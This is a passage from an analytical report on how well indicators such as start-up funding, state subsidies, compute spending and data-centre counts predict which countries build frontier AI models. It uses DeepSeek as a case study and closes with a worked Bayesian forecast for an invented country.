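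Company spending is usually better evidence of near-term compute than subsidies are. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, slightly more than the $47.5 billion that China's Big Fund raised for its entire third phase. OpenAI's spending pays for chips it can use immediately, while the Big Fund's investments may take years to produce anything. Those investments could still matter more to China in the long run than a year of rented compute would.

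The amount of computing power a budget buys depends on the chip and on when it is bought. By Epoch AI's rough prices, Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much peak speed per dollar as Huawei's best chip. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, finds that chip production has become a binding limit on the growth of computing power. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, so a developer that increased its budget by 60% would have got only about 23% more computing time.

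The company that pays for a data centre may not be the one that uses it. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and then agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. A forecast based on xAI's spending would have credited that computing power to xAI instead of Anthropic.

Plans are even less reliable. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the schedule depends on Huawei's production. DeepSeek plans to use the chips only to answer users, so even if they all arrive on time, they won't directly add to the computing power it has for training its next model.

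## How the indicators performed, and how to combine them

We can now compare several indicators from 2017 to 2024 with the models that countries later built. Few people in those years published forecasts with probabilities and dates, so in most cases we can only infer what someone who trusted the indicator would have expected.

### Four readings from 2017 to 2024

In 2017, the year of the State Council's AI plan, Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups and American ones received 38% (Singer and Sheehan 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*). A forecaster relying on funding would have expected China to catch up with the United States within a few years. In the early 2020s, many people in the Communist Party believed it largely had in key areas of AI. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it clear that China was behind.

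The Party's confidence had some basis, because Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. But that expertise was of limited help once the most advanced work shifted to large language models. The funding figure was also a doubtful measure of ability, because China's share had been only 11% the year before, and a country's relative ability is very unlikely to quadruple in a year.

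Other forecasts were too low. In October 2023, a guest on the podcast of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, said that China would lag for a while, partly because of its strict rules for AI models. The guest reconsidered more than a year later in a comment on ChinaTalk. The original forecast was reasonable by Epoch AI's index, which shows Chinese models trailing by seven months on average until the end of 2025. The argument about regulation was weaker. Singer and Sheehan report that regulators had already softened their rules for generative AI in July 2023, after companies and scholars objected to the draft.

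ITIF's August 2024 table showed the United States with five times as many AI firms as China and seven times as much investment, which suggested that a wide American lead would last. Six months later, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Epoch AI's index never showed a Chinese model level with the frontier in that period, so whether China caught up depends on the test, but the gap was small on both measures. ITIF's forecast that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up was a better guide than its table, but it could hardly be proved wrong because it gave no date.

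Stanford's composite ranking for 2023 put India fourth, the United Arab Emirates fifth and France sixth, with South Korea below all three. Two years later, South Korea had five notable models, the third most of any country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). France had one, and India and the United Arab Emirates don't appear on the report's chart.

### What observers could have known about DeepSeek

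Anyone tracking investment would have largely missed DeepSeek while it was building the models that made it famous. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran High-Flyer, one of China's four largest quantitative hedge funds, which trade using mathematical models. High-Flyer funded all of DeepSeek's work, and DeepSeek still had no plans to raise money in late 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates an interview Liang gave that July.

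DeepSeek had sold no shares to outside investors, which kept it out of the usual lists. The AI Index counts a company as newly funded only if it has raised more than $1.5 million, according to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), so a company with no outside investors would normally be missing. DeepSeek was also absent from the five "AI Tigers" in ITIF's report (Zhipu AI, Baichuan, Moonshot, MiniMax and 01.AI), which were start-ups valued at more than $1 billion. Such valuations usually come from selling shares to investors.

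The list of Tigers was of some use. By Stanford HAI's count, Zhipu (by then Z.ai) and Moonshot each produced three notable models in 2025, and MiniMax produced two. Baichuan and 01.AI aren't among the 20 organisations on its chart, while DeepSeek, which wasn't one of the Tigers, had four models.

ITIF's report also included test scores, which were much better evidence about DeepSeek than its list. On a Chinese-language test in June 2024, DeepSeek-V2 scored 76, level with models from Zhipu and SenseTime. Alibaba's best model scored 77 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81. ITIF reported at least 262 Chinese start-ups working on generative AI products, so a forecaster picking one at random would have had at most a 0.4% chance of choosing DeepSeek. The test narrowed the field to a handful. But one round of testing could still mislead. In April, Baichuan had tied with Zhipu for the best Chinese score.

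By the end of 2024 an observer could also have known that:

- in 2023 DeepSeek was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips
- in May 2024 it offered V2 at about a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo, and published a new design that cut one large use of memory by at least 87%
- ByteDance then cut the price of its flagship model to match, and other giants followed
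- late in the year a preview of R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests
- in December it released V3, whose weights anyone could download and test.

A low price alone could have meant that High-Flyer was subsidising the service. Liang said DeepSeek made a small profit, and engineers could use the published design to judge whether his claim was plausible.

The chips were informative too. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 A100s could have done V3's training computation in about five weeks. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 newer Nvidia Hopper chips, but a forecaster didn't need to believe this to take the company seriously.

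Liang told his interviewer that money had "never been the problem" for DeepSeek and that its problem was the ban on exporting advanced chips to China. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's leaders to get the same result. A forecaster who tracked subsidies was therefore tracking money, which by Liang's account DeepSeek didn't lack.

In December 2024 a careful observer could have ranked DeepSeek among China's best laboratories, but would have found it much harder to predict that its R1 model would match an American model within two months. If that outcome seems obvious now, it is probably because of hindsight.

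### State support before and after R1

Some analysts give the Chinese state more credit. A writer for the World Economic Forum (2025) argues that the 2017 plan and the local programmes that followed made China's rapid progress "all but inevitable". CNAS (2025) also stresses a decade of public money and political priority. The Atlantic Council's *Is DeepSeek a proof of concept?* argues that DeepSeek received no extensive direct benefits from the government but gained from the wider system of research and training. This seems right, since Liang studied at a Chinese university and nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad.

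This support helps explain why China had enough good engineers, but it would have done little to help forecast DeepSeek's success. The plan had been in force for five years when ChatGPT showed that China was behind, and hundreds of other start-ups could hire from the same universities. According to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, the heaviest state support went to semiconductors, so a forecaster looking for the most heavily subsidised companies would have found chipmakers.

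Singer and Sheehan report that China's leaders also seem to have been surprised. The government invited Liang to a policy symposium in January 2025 (Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*). In the same quarter, venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50% lower than a year earlier. Anyone forecasting from investment would have lowered their estimate of China's AI capability just as the country's best-known laboratory succeeded.

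The state invested directly in DeepSeek in 2026, more than a year after R1. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, wrote in May that the company's first outside cheque had come from the Chinese government. The funding round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan, of which the national AI fund supplied 1 billion, or about 2%, according to TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). Liang himself put in 20 billion. The fund may have more influence than its share suggests, because it was the only outside investor to keep voting rights, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports.

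DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan in October, about 27% of it from state investors, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. The state invested after DeepSeek had already succeeded, but a researcher who looked it up today would find an excellent laboratory with about 28 billion yuan of state money from that round alone, and could easily conclude that the money had built it.

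### Country orders in 2025

The AI Index for 2026 allows a broader test, because it gives firm counts, private investment and notable models for the same year.

| Country | Newly funded AI firms | Private investment (billion dollars) | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,953 | 285.9 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 172 | 5.9 | 1 |
| China | 161 | 12.4 | 30 |
| Germany | 92 | 3.9 | 0 |
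| France | 84 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Canada | 79 | 4.3 | 1 |
| South Korea | 59 | 1.8 | 5 |

Germany's count of zero models follows from Stanford HAI's total of two for Europe, since France and the United Kingdom account for both. The table omits India, where Stanford HAI counts 108 newly funded firms, because the chart of models doesn't list the country.

Britain had slightly more newly funded firms than China but one-thirtieth as many notable models. South Korea ranked last of the seven countries on firms and investment but third on models. LG AI Research produced four of the country's five notable models. LG is an old industrial group, so its laboratory, like DeepSeek, wouldn't show up in a count of newly funded start-ups.

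A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. For these seven countries, it is 0.33 between firms and models, and 0.59 between private investment and models. Without the United States, which leads on every measure, the correlations drop to −0.09 and 0.33.

Government spending is harder to test. Stanford HAI estimates that from 2013 to 2024 the United States spent $20.4 billion on AI, the United Kingdom $1.6 billion, Germany $505 million and France $320 million. It has no figure for China. The American total consists mostly of grants, while the European ones cover only contracts, often at their maximum value. If we count only contracts, the American total falls to $3.9 billion, which is less than three times the British total instead of 13 times.

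Counts of state-backed AI supercomputers do no better. By 2025 Europe and Central Asia had 44 and North America had 41, yet Europe produced two notable models that year and North America produced 51. These counts ignore the size of each machine, and private companies own most of the world's large AI clusters. Data centre counts also rank countries oddly, with around 525 each in Germany and the United Kingdom and 449 in China, according to Quartz.

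Counts of notable models are an imperfect measure of success too. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, partly for their citations or historical importance, and a notable model can be well behind the frontier. The list also changes between editions. The Next Web (2026) reports that China's count rose from 15 to 30 in a year, but Stanford HAI says releases fell in every major region. The 15 probably comes from an older edition, published before Epoch AI added more models for that year.

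With only seven countries, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The table therefore can't establish that investment is a better guide than firm counts, or that either is useless. The four earlier readings are even weaker statistical evidence, because three concern China and all were chosen after the results were known. They illustrate how these indicators can mislead, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

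### One assessment, worked through

The government of Arvenia, an invented country, reports 3,000 AI firms, a $20 billion AI fund, one open-weight model and one large data centre. We want to estimate the probability that within two years an Arvenian developer will have trained, from scratch, a model no more than six months behind the world's best on independent tests.

Four questions help to decide how much each item is worth.

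| Item | Who gains by inflating it? | What would it cost to fake? | Is it independent of the rest? | What outside check exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 firms | Ministries, cities and firms that want grants | A registration fee per firm | No, the fund may pay firms to register | Examine a random sample of 100 |
| $20 billion fund | Ministers and fund managers | Almost nothing to announce, a lot to pay out | No, it may finance everything else | Recipients' audited accounts |
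| Open model | Its developer and the ministry | Little with foreign weights, a full training run without them | Partly, it may depend on the data centre | Private tests, weight comparisons and training logs |
| Data centre | Its owner and the local government | Little for an empty building, billions for the chips | Partly, the fund may have paid for it | Satellite images, power use and chip purchases |

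The starting probability should come from other countries. Stanford's 2024 ranking covered the United States, China and 34 others. None of those 34 seems to have had such a model by the end of 2025, if Google DeepMind counts as American. A simple rule gives an event that hasn't happened in n cases a probability of 1/(n + 2). For 34 countries, that is 1/36, or about 3% (odds of 1 to 35).

The likelihood ratios below are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The firm count gets 1.1 because subsidies alone could explain it. The fund gets 1.2, and would get more if company accounts showed that an experienced developer had received the money and spent it on chips.

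Suppose satellite images, power records and chip purchases suggest that the data centre has 100,000 H100-equivalents on one network. This is about 6% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but enough for a large training run. If 60% of countries on course for the frontier would have such a site, compared with 30% of similar countries not on course, the likelihood ratio is 2.

Independent testers then find that the model is nine months behind the world's best. Its origin matters more than anything else in the assessment, so we need separate probabilities for the two possibilities:

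| What outsiders find | If Arvenia will succeed | If it won't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model this good, trained from scratch | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| A model this good, built on foreign weights | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| A model this good, origin unknown | 60% | 30% | 2 |

The estimate moves as follows:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | – | 3% |
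| 3,000 firms | 1.1 | 3% |
| $20 billion fund | 1.2 | 4% |
| Data centre | 2 | 7% |
| Open model, origin unknown | 2 | 13% |

If training logs and early checkpoints then show that the developer trained the model from scratch, the ratio of 6 replaces the 2 in the last row and the estimate rises to 31%. If the weights turn out to be foreign, the ratio is 1.2 and the estimate falls to 8%, barely above its level before the model appeared. The estimate could fall further if the data centre has been running for a year, because a capable team would probably have used it to train its own model.

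If the developer hid its use of foreign weights, the forecaster should also distrust its other claims, including those about the data centre. Developers in any country can be tempted to hide this. ITIF describes a 2024 controversy over Llama 3-V, a Stanford University model that looked suspiciously like MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest. The Chinese model was itself built on a model from the American company Meta, as its name suggests.

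A less careful forecaster might give the firm count and the fund a ratio of 3 each, treat them as independent and assume that the model was Arvenian. With the same starting point and the same treatment of the data centre, that forecaster would get 76% instead of 8%.

The starting probability also affects the result a lot. A forecaster who began at 10% would reach 64% for a model trained from scratch and 26% for one built on foreign weights. If forecasters publish their starting probability and each ratio, readers can see whether they disagree about Arvenia or only about how often countries reach the frontier.

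### What should move the forecast within a year

Suppose the model did rest on foreign weights, so the estimate is 8%. The most useful new evidence would be a second model from the same team, with training records that outsiders can inspect and a score on private tests no more than nine months behind the best. If such a model were five times as likely to appear in a country on course to succeed as in one on course to fail, its release would raise the estimate to 31%. If the team released nothing new for a year, and that were five times as likely in a country on course to fail, the estimate would drop to about 2%.

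Evidence that one developer was using most of the data centre for training should raise the estimate. The ratio of 2 would be too high if the data centre stayed half empty or rented its chips to thousands of small customers. If the foreign developer stops releasing its weights, the forecaster should also watch Arvenia's next model, which would show how much the team could do by itself.

An increase from 3,000 to 4,000 firms should move the estimate by less than one percentage point. So should a second $20 billion fund, until the money reaches a developer that can use it.
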